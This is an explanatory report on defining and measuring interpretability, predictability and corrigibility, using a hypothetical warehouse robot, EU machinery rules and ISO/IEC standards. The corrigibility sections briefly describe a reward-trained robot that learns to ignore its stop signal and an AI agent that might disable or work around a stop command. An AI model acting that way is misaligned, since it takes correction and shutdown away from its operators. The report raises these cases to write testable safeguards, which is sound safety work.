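# Interpretability, predictability and corrigibility of machines: how engineers define them and why they are hard to measure

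## The three properties and the machine used as an example

Engineers and regulators ask for interpretability, predictability and corrigibility in machines that act without a person directing every step. A machine is interpretable to the extent that it represents information in a form that people or automatic tools can read and use. It is predictable to the extent that someone who knows its earlier states and inputs can correctly say in advance what it will do. It is corrigible if people can correct it by stopping it, redirecting it or changing how it works. These terms apply to an old lift controller as much as to an AI system of 2026, though the lift raises far fewer difficulties.

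In *Interpretability requirements*, written for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, Ward sorts the people who need interpretability by what they need explained and when. Developers mostly need to understand the logic of the whole model, so that they can find gaps in the training data, choose between models and work out where the system will misbehave. An end user needs the reason for a single decision, and an accident investigator needs the same thing afterwards, perhaps for a court. If nobody can interpret the machine, the investigator has a record of what happened but no explanation of why, and the developer has to guess which part to change.

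Predictability matters most to the people who work near the machine. A forklift driver who cannot tell whether a robot will give way must either brake every time or risk a collision. Predictability also includes timing, because a stop that comes a second late does not protect the person in front of the robot. The IEEE white paper *A Landscape for the Development of Dependable Machines* describes a dependable machine as one that performs "in a time-deterministic manner" as well as safely and reliably.

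Corrigibility matters to the operator, meaning the person or body entitled to run, stop or change the machine. Without it, a fault remains even after everyone has found and understood it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires versions of all three properties in machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Where relevant, such a machine must tell operators, in a comprehensible manner, what it is going to do (predictability) and why (interpretability). Its control system must keep it from acting outside its defined task and movement space, and it must "be possible at all times to correct" the machine (corrigibility). The same clauses also limit correction. The manufacturer must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, even when an operator makes them, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software.

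According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), these clauses became more important on 27 July 2026, when an amending law made the Machinery Regulation, rather than the EU's AI Act, the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to incorporate the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into it, so some of the requirements manufacturers will have to meet do not yet have their final wording.

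### A warehouse robot with two controllers

The running example is a hypothetical robot that carries crates along warehouse aisles where people also walk. Ten times a second, it chooses one of four actions: continue, slow, stop, or detour through a side aisle. All figures about the robot in this report are invented for illustration.

An input is anything that passes from the environment to the machine. This robot's inputs are the readings of a laser scanner that measures distances all round it, and any signal from a stop button or a supervisor's radio. An output passes from the machine to the environment, and this robot's output is the movement that its motors and brakes produce. The state is everything about the machine at one moment that, together with its inputs, affects what it does next. It includes the robot's speed, its load, the action it is carrying out, the contents of its program,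 and a timer that keeps it still for two seconds after any stop, whatever the scanner shows. Two of these robots can therefore receive identical inputs and behave differently if one of them stopped a second ago.

A transition is the change from one state to the next. The present state and input determine most transitions for a robot alone in a room, but not for one in a shared aisle. *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Jordan, Day and Ingram, 2017) quotes two computer scientists, Shoham and Tennenholtz, who explain that the state an agent ends up in also depends on the actions and states of other agents.

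The robot comes in two versions that differ only in the controller, the part that turns inputs into a choice of action. The first version uses a table of rules. A preliminary program reduces the scanner readings to three facts: how far away the nearest person is, whether that person is moving toward the robot's path, and whether the side aisle is free. Distance is divided into three bands and the other two facts are yes or no, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and the table holds one rule for each.

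| Nearest person | Side aisle free | Side aisle blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 m, moving toward the path | 1: stop | 2: stop |
| Under 1.5 m, not moving toward the path | 3: stop | 4: stop |
| 1.5 to 4 m, moving toward the path | 5: detour | 6: stop |
| 1.5 to 4 m, not moving toward the path | 7: slow | 8: slow |
| Over 4 m, moving toward the path | 9: slow | 10: slow |
| Over 4 m and not moving toward the path, or nobody in range | 11: continue | 12: continue |

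The second version uses a neural network, a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. Layers of simple units multiply the numbers they receive by stored numbers called weights, add up the results and pass them on. A training program sets the weights. It feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired answer, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The robot's maker trained its network on 50,000 recorded aisle situations, each of which a safety engineer had marked with one of the four actions. The network has 200,000 weights. It takes in 360 distance readings and the robot's speed and produces four scores, one for each action. The robot carries out the action with the highest score.

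ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) distinguishes symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicitly defined rules, as the table does, from subsymbolic AI, which relies on an implicit encoding of information that can come from experience or raw data, as the network does. This contrast makes the table seem slightly more readable than it is. Much of the processing happens in the preliminary program, which decides what counts as a person. If that program is itself a trained network, the 12 rules are readable but depend on the output of a network that is not.

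The maker froze the weights before delivery, so the network does not keep learning in the warehouse, and any retraining produces a new version. This can matter legally because, according to a European Parliament summary, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partially self-evolving and uses machine learning. A fixed rule table falls outside that category. Whether a frozen network falls inside it depends on how "self-evolving" is interpreted, and a manufacturer would want to settle that before drawing up a test plan.

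Both versions have the same emergency stop button, wired straight to the brakes, and the same radio link to a supervisor. The European Union rules limit a supervisor's remote control of an autonomous mobile machine to stopping it, starting it, or moving it to a safe position. They also require such a machine to work in an enclosed and protected zone, to carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or to do both if the risk requires it. This robot relies on detection rather than an enclosure, so an error in its controller can cause it to hit a person.

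Later sections also cover machines much more complex than the warehouse robot. A language model is a neural network, far larger than the robot's, that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. A program can run it repeatedly to produce answers, computer code or plans. ISO/IEC defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals, a definition that includes the warehouse robot. The term now mostly means a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop, with access to tools such as a web browser, so that the result of each action becomes part of the next input. The state of such an agent includes all the text it is working from and any files it has written and can read again. This state grows as the agent works, and it has too many possible values to list in a table.

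### Requirements and the documents they come from

A requirement is a statement of what a machine must do or be, written so that a test can show whether the machine meets it. For example, the robot might be required to stop before travelling another 0.8 m when a person appears within 1.5 m.

Engineers check a requirement by verification and validation. Jordan and colleagues' glossary reprints definitions of both from United States federal rules on medical devices. Verification provides objective evidence that the machine fulfils its specified requirements, and validation provides objective evidence that it can consistently meet the needs of a specific intended use. Suppose an engineer pushes an upright dummy into the robot's path fifty times and the robot stops within 0.8 m every time. That verifies the requirement, at least for upright dummies. But when a worker crouches at the bottom shelf,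 the scanner's beam passes over her head, so the robot is unsafe in the aisle even though it passed its test. Validation is meant to catch this kind of fault. The glossary also gives a second pair of definitions, from computer simulation, in which verification concerns the accuracy of a calculation and validation its agreement with experiment. A test report should state which pair it uses.

The gap between the two checks is especially wide for these properties. It is easy to verify that the robot's screen displays a reason for every detour, but harder to tell whether that reason is the true one or helps anyone who reads it.

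The wording of requirements comes from documents that differ in authority. ISO, the international standards organisation, says an International Standard provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, and test methods can be standards too. A Technical Specification covers work that is still developing, or for which the parties cannot yet agree on a standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use and collects feedback. A Technical Report contains informative data. A glossary collects the meanings people give to words, and Jordan and colleagues state that the meanings in their glossary are not "definitive, final, mandatory". A document made up largely of definitions can still be a standard, as the ISO/IEC vocabulary is, so a document's authority depends more on the status stated on its cover than on its kind of content.

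A buyer's contract can require a supplier to conform to a standard, but a clause that cites a technical report or a glossary may give the supplier nothing to conform to. Standards are voluntary, but a law can give them legal effect. In the EU, a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. EUROGIP reports that, as of August 2026, no harmonised standard on AI was available under the Machinery Regulation. Until one is, manufacturers may rely on standards that support the AI Act for that presumption, where those standards cover the relevant requirements.

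### One property without the others

Specialists treat the three properties as separate, not as one general quality of being under control, and the example of the robot supports this. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has separate clauses for controllability, explainability and predictability. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues ask separately whether a system's internal states are interpretable, whether its behaviour is predictable, and whether an operator can intervene while it runs.

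If the warehouse has side aisles on both sides, the maker might add a line to rule 5 of the rule table that picks the left or right aisle at random, to spread the traffic. Anyone could read that line, but the robot would become unpredictable at that turn, because no reader could guess the direction correctly more than half the time.

Something similar happens without any randomness. Under rule 5, the robot begins a detour because a woman is walking toward its path. If she steps into the side aisle to make room, she blocks that aisle and the robot stops under rule 6. If she stands still in the main aisle, the robot continues slowly under rule 7. The robot's position five seconds later therefore depends on her. Each input fixes the robot's choice, so the unpredictability comes from her. A predictability requirement therefore has to specify whether it covers the robot's behaviour given its inputs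 or its behaviour some seconds ahead, when nobody knows the inputs yet.

Suppose the maker burns the original table into a chip that nobody can rewrite, seals the housing, and leaves out the stop button and the radio link. Suppose also that the preliminary program mistakes a person behind a tall trolley for shelving. Within a week the staff know exactly how the robot will behave near trolleys, but they can do nothing about it. The European Union rules would keep this machine off the market, but only because it has no stop control. They require a control that brings a machine safely to a complete halt and, with few exceptions, an emergency stop as well. They also require that correction be possible at all times, but only for machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic, which a fixed table does not have. If the maker put back only the button, the staff could halt the robot, but it would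 make the same mistake after every restart. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish interruptibility, the ability to halt a system, from the ability to modify it or update its goals, and use the word corrigibility only for the latter. In the wider sense used here, corrigibility includes both, though a machine can have either without the other.

The network version of the robot is easy to stop but hard to interpret. Its stop button halts it in 0.6 seconds whatever the network computes, because the signal bypasses the network. If the maker had instead fed the signal to the network as another input, how reliably the robot stopped would depend on its training. The robot also makes detours around pallets wrapped in foil, and no one can find the reason among the network's 200,000 weights.

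An opaque network can still be predictable. The network gives the same scores for the same readings when its weights are frozen, and a shift leader who has watched it for six months might correctly forecast 98 of its next 100 actions without looking at any of its weights. It is less clear how accurate her forecasts would be in a rebuilt warehouse.

The properties reinforce one another. Ward counts predicting future behaviour and correcting it effectively among the uses of interpretability, and the robot illustrates this. Someone who dislikes rule 9 can change one cell of the table and immediately see that the other eleven rules still stand. To make the same change in the network, the maker has to collect new examples, retrain, and check whether the robot's behaviour has changed elsewhere. A good result on one property is therefore some reason to expect a good result on another, but the other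 still has to be tested.

To show that a machine has one of these properties, an engineer first defines the property for that machine and its intended use, precisely enough to test. None of the three can be measured directly, so she then chooses a proxy, a quantity she can measure instead, such as the share of the robot's actions that staff predict correctly or the time the robot takes to stop after someone presses the button. She runs the tests and combines the results with whatever else she knows to argue that the machine has the property in its intended use.

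## Writing a definition that can be tested

Everyday definitions of the three properties are too loose to test. If interpretability only means representing information in a form that people or automatic tools can read and use, the network version of the warehouse robot already has it. Its 200,000 weights are stored in a file that any computer can open, but nobody can tell from that file why the robot detours around a pallet wrapped in foil.

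Predictability has a similar problem if it only means that someone who knows the machine's earlier states and inputs can say what it will do. An engineer with a copy of the frozen network can feed it the robot's readings and name the next action correctly every time. The robot would then count as predictable even though a forklift driver, who has no copy and no time to consult one, can't tell what it will do next. Corrigibility is also too easy to satisfy if it only means that people can correct the machine, because the robot would qualify as long as somebody can take out its battery.

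Almost every machine would pass a test of these definitions, so a pass would tell a buyer nothing.

### Where published definitions come from

No standard is known to contain the everyday definitions in those words, so a requirement should not present them as quotations. The definition of interpretability may come from an older definition of data. In 1990, the IEEE's glossary of software engineering, standard 610.12, defined data as a representation of facts, concepts or instructions suitable for communication, interpretation or processing by humans or by automatic means. ISO/IEC 2382, an older vocabulary of information technology, defines data in much the same way. The resemblance doesn't prove that the definition of interpretability came from either source, but it does show why the file of weights meets that definition so easily, since the weights are data and every digital machine contains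 a lot of data.

The 2017 glossary that Jordan and colleagues compiled for IEEE's committees on the ethics of autonomous systems has no entry for interpretability, explainability, predictability or corrigibility. The nearest entries are control, data, information, test and transparency. Each entry has five columns: ordinary language, the computational disciplines, engineering, government and social science, and ethics and philosophy. The engineering column for "control" contains only an invitation to send in suggestions. The computational column describes an adaptive controller, which modifies its own behaviour as conditions change, and the government column lists workplace measures such as fume hoods. The computational and engineering columns for "transparency" are empty.

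These gaps follow from the way the compilers worked. Committee chairs nominated terms that they thought needed explaining, and the compilers added others. They then searched journal articles from 1970 to 2017 for each term together with words beginning "defin", followed up the references, and looked for either the most commonly cited definition or the "most capacious" (broadest) one. When this search failed, they turned to Google Scholar and specialist dictionaries. Control is the subject of a whole branch of engineering, so the empty engineering column under "control" doesn't mean that engineers have no definition of it. The definitions that were included are there because they are widely cited or broad, and neither quality makes a definition easy to test. Jordan and colleagues offer the entries as "a repository of possibilities" for discussion.

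They planned an updated version of the glossary to accompany the final edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a book of principles for autonomous and intelligent systems. The book's First Edition lists the glossary as a separate project and has no glossary chapter. If a later version exists, it is hard to find, so anyone who cites the glossary should give the version and date.

*The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes a glossary of 511 terms from the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST deliberately did not choose between the terms' meanings. Each term can have up to five definitions, and 218 have at least two. "Accuracy" has five. One defines it as the percentage of correct predictions on a specific data set, and another as a qualitative assessment of freedom from error, so a supplier and a buyer could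 both cite the glossary in good faith and still disagree about whether accuracy is a number. When Atherton and colleagues found no written definition of a term, they sometimes used the definition of a similar one, so it is worth checking an entry's source before relying on it.

Lists of terms can also serve a policy purpose. For *EU US Terminology and Taxonomy Artificial Intelligence Second Edition*, a group of experts revised a shared list after public comment. They gave priority to comments that helped people understand a risk-based approach to AI and that advanced cooperation between the European Union and the United States. Those are sensible aims for a list that officials on both sides have to share, but a definition can meet both without giving engineers a way to test a system against it.

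The ISO/IEC vocabulary of 2022 is more useful to that engineer because it settles on a meaning that a contract can cite. It defines predictability as a property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about a system's output. Explainability, its nearest equivalent to interpretability, means that a system expresses the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. Transparency means that relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system.

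The definition of explainability rightly excludes the file of weights. It also excludes a coded log from the robot that only a monitoring program can decode, because a human can't understand it. The everyday definition of interpretability includes such a log, since an automatic tool can read it. The ISO/IEC definition of predictability refers to the stakeholder rather than to earlier states. It doesn't specify what the stakeholder knows, so it could apply to the forklift driver or to the engineer with the copy. Much of the meaning of these definitions depends on words such as "reliable", "important" and "appropriate", and whoever writes the requirement has to replace them with something a tester can check.

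Other sources disagree even about whether interpretability is a property of a model or a field of study. The University of Edinburgh's *British Sign Language Glossaries of Curriculum Terms* defines it as the degree to which a person can understand how an AI model produces its outputs. A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the word for the study of how to understand machine learning systems and how to design ones that people can easily understand, and notes that people often call this explainability. A requirement for a robot could use the first definition but not the second, because a field of study isn't a property that a machine can have.

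### Corrigibility and the terms used in its place

The word corrigibility comes from a different community. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI, had been discussing the idea but had no settled name for it. In May 2014 Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to the public, suggested "corrigible" in an online discussion and gave its dictionary meaning, capable of being corrected, rectified or reformed. Soares and colleagues introduced the technical term in *Corrigibility* (2015), which defines a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist being shut down or changed.

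That requires more than the dictionary sense does. A system that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it if someone switches the system off, so it has a reason to prevent that. The warehouse robot has no such reason, because its network learned to copy the actions a safety engineer had marked. But suppose the maker had trained the network by rewarding it for each crate delivered, and had sent the stop signal through the network. Training could then have favoured weights that made the robot ignore the signal, because robots that ignore it deliver more crates. People could still correct such a robot by removing its battery, so it would be corrigible in Miles's sense but not in that of Soares and colleagues.

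Their definition also makes the creators the judges of what counts as a correction. The robot's creators are the manufacturer's engineers, and its operator is the warehouse company. If the company wants the robot to stop slowing down near people so that it can move more crates, its managers may consider this a correction, and the engineers may consider it tampering. European Union rules require the manufacturer to prevent such changes if they could create a hazard. A requirement for corrigibility therefore has to specify who may make which corrections.

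Engineering standards mostly use other words. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines controllability as the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in a system's functioning. ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, is a quality model for AI systems, meaning a structured list of the characteristics by which people judge software. Under usability, it lists user controllability, the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in good time. Under security, it lists intervenability, the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or a hazard. It builds on ISO/IEC 25010, the general quality model for software, which also defines modifiability, the degree to which someone can change a product effectively and efficiently without introducing defects or lowering its quality.

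Most of what people want from a corrigible warehouse robot falls under these terms. A worker who presses the stop button because the robot is blocking her way relies on user controllability. A supervisor who sends a radio signal to prevent a collision relies on intervenability. The maker needs modifiability to fix the robot's detours around foil. The network version of the robot does well on the first two and poorly on modifiability, a difference that a single score for corrigibility would hide.

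None of these terms deals directly with a machine that works against the correction. This hardly matters for a button wired straight to the brakes, but it matters more for an AI agent that can edit files, since the program that passes on the stop command may be one of them. The definition in *Corrigibility Research* is therefore useful to engineers who write requirements for agents, even if the word "corrigibility" is rare in their standards. IEEE's committee on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was preparing a chapter for *Ethically Aligned Design* that might have made the word more common, but did not have it ready in time for the First Edition.

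In *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023) describe IEEE 7007, a 2021 standard that sets out a formal vocabulary for robot ethics. They give another IEEE definition, in which a system's transparency is the extent to which it discloses the processes or parameters that relate to its functioning.

| Term | Source | What has to hold | Whose understanding or action counts | Graded |
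|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | University of Edinburgh | A person can understand how the model produces its outputs | A person | Yes |
| Explainability | ISO/IEC vocabulary | The system expresses the important factors behind its results | Humans | Not stated |
| Transparency | ISO/IEC vocabulary | Appropriate information about the system is available | Relevant stakeholders | Not stated |
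| Transparency | Houghtaling and colleagues | The system discloses its processes or parameters | Nobody named | Yes |
| Predictability | ISO/IEC vocabulary | Reliable assumptions about the output are possible | Stakeholders | Not stated |
| Controllability | ISO/IEC vocabulary | Intervention in the system's functioning is possible | A human or other external agent | Not stated |
| User controllability | ISO/IEC 25059 | Appropriate and timely intervention is possible | A user | Yes |
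| Intervenability | ISO/IEC 25059 | Intervention in time to prevent harm or a hazard is possible | An operator | Yes |
| Modifiability | ISO/IEC 25010 | Change is possible without new defects or lower quality | Nobody named | Yes |
| Corrigibility | *Corrigibility Research* | The system cooperates with corrective interventions | Its creators | No |

### What the engineer has to decide

The published definitions differ partly because their writers made different choices, often without pointing them out. An engineer writing a requirement has to make the same choices openly, because each one changes the test.

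A definition can describe a property of the machine alone or of the machine together with the people who deal with it. Transparency as Houghtaling and colleagues define it belongs to the machine alone. The robot's maker could disclose every parameter of its network by printing out all 200,000 weights. A tester can check this without recruiting anybody, and two testers will get the same result, but the printout would not help anyone in the warehouse.

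Testing against the University of Edinburgh definition requires a person, so the result depends on who that person is. An engineer might understand a record that means nothing to a temporary worker on her first day. One of the definitions of transparency that Jordan and colleagues collected, in the column for government and social science, requires whoever discloses information to take account of the "computational and cognitive capacities" of those who receive it. Tests with people cost more and their results vary more, but for these three properties they are usually closer to what the buyer wants. This is true even of corrigibility, because a short worker can't stop a robot with excellent brakes if the stop button is on top of a tall stack of crates.

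A definition that refers to people has to specify which people and what they need to understand. Ward points out that an explanation can be the model itself, if it is simple enough, or a second model that approximates it, and that neither suits a non-technical audience. The 12-rule table shows anyone who can read a table exactly how the first robot chooses its actions. But a shift leader who wants to know why the robot stopped at 10:40 needs only the rule that applied then and what the preliminary program classified as a person.

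The engineer also has to choose between a yes-or-no definition and a graded one. A graded definition fits these properties better, since a robot whose actions people forecast correctly 98 times in 100 is more predictable than one whose actions they forecast correctly 70 times in 100. But a requirement needs a pass threshold, and the definitions in the table don't set one. ISO/IEC 25059 mentions a degree of intervenability without specifying how much is enough, and a single threshold would hardly suit every kind of machine. The threshold has to be based on what happens in this particular warehouse when the property fails. A yes-or-no definition avoids the need for a threshold, but a single failure in a thousand trials then leaves the tester unsure whether the machine has the property.

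The last parts of a definition are the conditions and the period, which writers often leave out. ISO/IEC's technical specification on trustworthiness, TS 5723 (2022), includes both when it defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. None of the definitions in the table has an equivalent phrase, although the two from ISO/IEC 25059 mention timeliness. A result for the robot's predictability might apply only to daytime shifts, dry floors and the present layout of the shelves, and it stops applying when the maker installs a new version of the network.

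The longer the period over which someone has to predict the robot, the more testing is needed. Jordan and colleagues reprint a distinction from software engineering between branch testing, which exercises each turning point in a program at least once, and path testing, which covers every route through the program and is impractical even for small programs. Twelve tests are enough to try each rule in the robot's table once. But the robot chooses an action ten times a second, so in one second it could in principle apply any of 12¹⁰ sequences of rules, or about 62 billion. Most of those sequences could never happen in a real aisle, because people don't jump back and forth between distance bands every tenth of a second, but "predictable over the next second" is still a very different requirement from "predictable at the next choice".

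### Broad definitions and narrow ones

Laws and vocabularies need broad definitions because they have to outlast particular machines. When European Union rules require a machine to inform operators in a comprehensible manner, the wording can apply to a screen, a lamp, a spoken warning or a kind of display that nobody has built yet. Broad wording is also harder to evade. If the robot only had to stop for an upright dummy, its maker could tune it to recognise the dummy, which would not satisfy a requirement to stop for people. Broad definitions also help specialists from different fields talk to each other, as Atherton and colleagues wanted their glossary to do.

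Narrow definitions help people compare test results and settle disputes. If two laboratories test the same robot for "predictable behaviour" but define the term differently, they may reach opposite results without either making a mistake. The buyer then can't compare two suppliers, and a court can't easily tell whether a supplier has broken its contract.

Broad definitions can also cover cases that make them less useful. Houghtaling and colleagues give the example of a simple industrial robot that halts whenever it detects movement in its working area. They write that one can use the terms of IEEE 7007 to describe this robot as selecting plans under the constraints of an ethical theory, which its designers built into the code. This description fits the standard's definitions, but it puts the robot in the same class as a care robot that has to decide whether to respect a patient's refusal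 of medicine. A buyer would therefore learn little from knowing that a robot belongs to this class.

The same standard shows that definitions can be extremely exact without being narrow. The working group wrote its definitions as formal statements in logic, which a computer can process, to make miscommunication between people and programs less likely. But the group deliberately avoided tying them to any particular machine or technology, and expected developers to extend them for each application. A developer who applied them to the warehouse robot would still have to add what the robot should disclose, to whom and how fast.

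This division of labour also seems right for the three properties. The contract should keep the broad definition to state what the buyer wants, and beneath it the engineer should write a narrow requirement that a tester can apply to this machine. Keeping both lets people notice when the narrow one is wrong. If the robot passes its predictability test but forklift drivers keep braking for it because they can't tell what it is about to do, it has met the requirement without being predictable, and the engineer should rewrite the requirement.

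### Three requirements for the robot

The transparency principle in IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is a good starting point for interpretability: "The basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable" (A/IS stands for autonomous and intelligent systems). The principle is clear enough, but as a requirement for the robot it leaves open what a basis is, who has to discover it, and how long they may take. A testable version could read as follows.

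> The robot shall save a record naming the person or object that caused each stop or detour, and keep the record for 30 days. Given a record and four floor plans of the aisle, shift leaders with one hour's training shall pick the matching plan within two minutes in at least 90 of 100 cases. When a test engineer removes the named person or object from the saved scanner readings and replays them, the controller shall choose a different action in at least 95 of 100 cases.

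The requirement covers only stops and detours because the robot chooses an action 36,000 times an hour and nobody will ask about most of those choices. An inspector can check the first sentence from the robot's records. The second tests the records on shift leaders, and its pass mark of 90 is well above the 25 they would average by guessing. The third checks whether the record gives the true cause, since a robot could produce clear and convincing records that have nothing to do with its choices.

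A truthful record would fail that last check if two people were standing close to the robot, because removing either one would leave the robot stopped for the other. The test should therefore use scenes with a single likely cause. The engineer also has to replace the removed person's readings, for example with the distances to the shelves behind. If she does this badly, the network may change its action because the new readings look odd.

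A buyer might first write the predictability requirement as "The robot shall behave predictably around people." Forklift drivers care more about where the robot will be in a few seconds than about what its controller chooses for given inputs. If a forklift in this warehouse needs two seconds to stop, it is reasonable to predict the robot's position two seconds ahead.

> Ten forklift drivers, each with at least a month's experience in the warehouse, shall watch 100 recordings of the robot, filmed from a forklift's cab during ordinary day shifts. After each recording, the driver shall predict the action the robot was carrying out two seconds after the recording ended. The recordings shall include 25 examples of each of the four actions. The drivers shall average at least 90 correct answers, and no driver shall more than once predict a stop when the robot continued.

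The equal numbers matter because the robot continues most of the time in a quiet warehouse, so a driver who always answered "continue" could otherwise score well without being able to predict anything. One kind of error has a separate limit because it is more dangerous. A driver who wrongly expects the robot to continue will brake unnecessarily, but one who wrongly expects it to stop may drive into it.

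A maker could fairly object that the robot might fail this test only because pedestrians changed direction. The buyer can answer by adding a second requirement, for the controller alone, that it must always choose the same action given the same state and the same readings. The frozen network meets that requirement, but the version of the rule table that picks a side aisle at random does not.

For corrigibility, the European Union requires that it "be possible at all times to correct" a machine with self-evolving behaviour. This wording covers both stopping the machine and changing how it works. The two need separate requirements because they are done by different people and on very different timescales.

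> When someone presses the stop button, the robot shall come to rest within 0.6 seconds, whatever it is doing, at any permitted speed and load, including while its program is starting or loading a new version. It shall do this in all of 200 trials, and shall stay at rest until the operator restarts it.

> When the operator reports a wrong action, the maker shall supply a corrected version within ten working days. The new version shall choose the right action in at least 48 of 50 repeats of the reported situation. It shall choose a different action from the old version in no more than ten of 1,000 recorded situations where the operator had accepted the old version's action. The operator shall be able to return to the old version within 15 minutes.

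The stopping requirement replaces "at all times" with a list of times, including the start-up and update periods that a tester might otherwise forget. Taking out the battery no longer meets the requirement, because nobody can do it in 0.6 seconds. The requirement for changes is based on the condition, in the definition of modifiability, that a change should not introduce new defects. The limit of ten changed actions is crude, because one new failure to stop for a person would be worse than ten unnecessary detours. A stricter buyer would allow no changes in situations where the old version correctly stopped.

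These two requirements are enough for a robot whose stop button bypasses its trained network. For an AI agent with access to its own files, or a robot whose stop signal passes through the network, the engineer would need to add that the system shall not disable, delay or work around the stop command. To test that requirement, she would have to give the system a real opportunity to violate it.

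## Why the properties cannot be measured directly

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) has a vocabulary for metrology, the science of measurement, that helps show what goes wrong when people try to measure interpretability, predictability or corrigibility. Its entry *2.1 measurement* describes measurement as using experiments to find values that people can reasonably assign to a quantity. This requires a description of the quantity that suits the intended use of the result, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system, meaning one checked against known values.

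JCGM's *2.3 measurand* defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured", whereas the previous edition of the vocabulary defined it as the "particular quantity subject to measurement". The newer wording allows for an instrument that responds to something other than what its user intended to measure. According to *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, analysts must therefore think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it when they publish the result.

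Some measurands can be measured directly. For example, an engineer can use a tape to measure how far the warehouse robot travels after someone presses the stop button. *Direct (method of) measurement* (2001), an entry in the online electrical engineering dictionary Electropedia, describes this kind of measurement as one that needs no calculation from other quantities. The robot's kinetic energy can be measured indirectly. The engineer weighs the loaded robot, measures its speed, and applies the formula ½mv², so a 400 kg robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has 450 joules of kinetic energy. Electropedia's *indirect (method of) measurement* (2001) requires the measured quantities to be "linked to the measurand by a known relationship", which in this case is the formula.

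Nobody knows how to calculate a machine's interpretability, predictability or corrigibility from quantities that engineers can measure. For example, an engineer can count how many of a robot's actions a forklift driver forecasts correctly, but has no formula for converting that count into the robot's predictability.

She could avoid the problem by defining predictability as the share of correct forecasts in her test, which is easy to measure. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed something similar for all scientific concepts in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he identified a concept with the operations people use to measure it. But every change to the test would then create a new property. It would also make no sense to say that a robot had passed while drivers still couldn't tell what it was about to do, which people who buy robots want to be able to say.

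### From a count to a verdict

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15939, 2017) describes a standard way for software engineers to get from observations to decisions. It starts with a base measure, which is an attribute and a method for quantifying it. In the robot's predictability test, the number of recordings a driver watches is a base measure, and so is the number after which she names the right action. A derived measure combines two or more such values, such as the fraction of recordings after which she is right, which is 0.91 if she is right after 91 of 100.

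An indicator is a measure that helps someone make a decision. It comes from a model, which combines a calculation with decision criteria such as a threshold. Here the driver scores 0.91, above the threshold of 0.90, so the verdict is that forklifts and the robot can share the aisle.

The arithmetic in this chain is sound, but the link between the attribute the engineer counts and what the buyer needs to know is doubtful. ISO/IEC/IEEE calls that link the measurable concept and defines it as an "abstract relationship between attributes of entities and information needs". The standard sets out a process for choosing measures but doesn't recommend particular ones, so the engineer has to supply the relationship.

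The ISO/IEC 25000 series on software quality offers some help with measurement. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), numbered 25020, provides a framework for building quality measures out of smaller elements. An element is a property together with a method for quantifying it and sometimes a mathematical transformation (ISO/IEC, *Systems and software engineering*, 2012). Other parts of the series contain ready-made measures for ordinary software. A draft revision of one of them, ISO/IEC (2026), describes its measures as chosen for their practical value and encourages users to refine them.

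Standards give engineers less help in measuring AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), the quality model that defines user controllability and intervenability, repeats a warning from an earlier report that an AI system's success "may not always be measurable by conventional approaches to software testing". The guidance for applying that model, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), gives no exact measurements or thresholds because these vary with the system. Its planned replacement, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, is meant to include a set of measures, but ISO lists it as under development. An engineer who needs a number for intervenability today therefore has to design the measure first.

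### Scales, and why averages of ratings mislead

A number's scale determines what an engineer may do with it. On a nominal scale, the values are only categories, such as the causes of the robot's stops. On an ordinal scale, they are rankings. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences in the attribute. A ratio scale also has a zero that means none of the attribute. Stopping time is on a ratio scale, so 1.2 seconds is twice as long as 0.6 seconds. But 20 °C isn't twice as warm as 10 °C, because 0 °C is only the freezing point of water.

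Ratings are usually ordinal. JCGM's *1.26 ordinal quantity* gives the example of abdominal pain rated from zero to five, and notes that differences and ratios of such values have no physical meaning. Averaging ratings can therefore mislead, because an average depends on differences.

Suppose five shift leaders rate two formats for the robot's records on a scale of 1 to 5. A 3 means "I could guess why it stopped" and a 4 means "I know why it stopped". The maker then decides that knowing is worth much more than guessing and rescores every 4 as a 7 and every 5 as an 8, which keeps the ratings in the same order.

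| | Ratings | Mean | Mean after rescoring | Median before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Format B | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2 |

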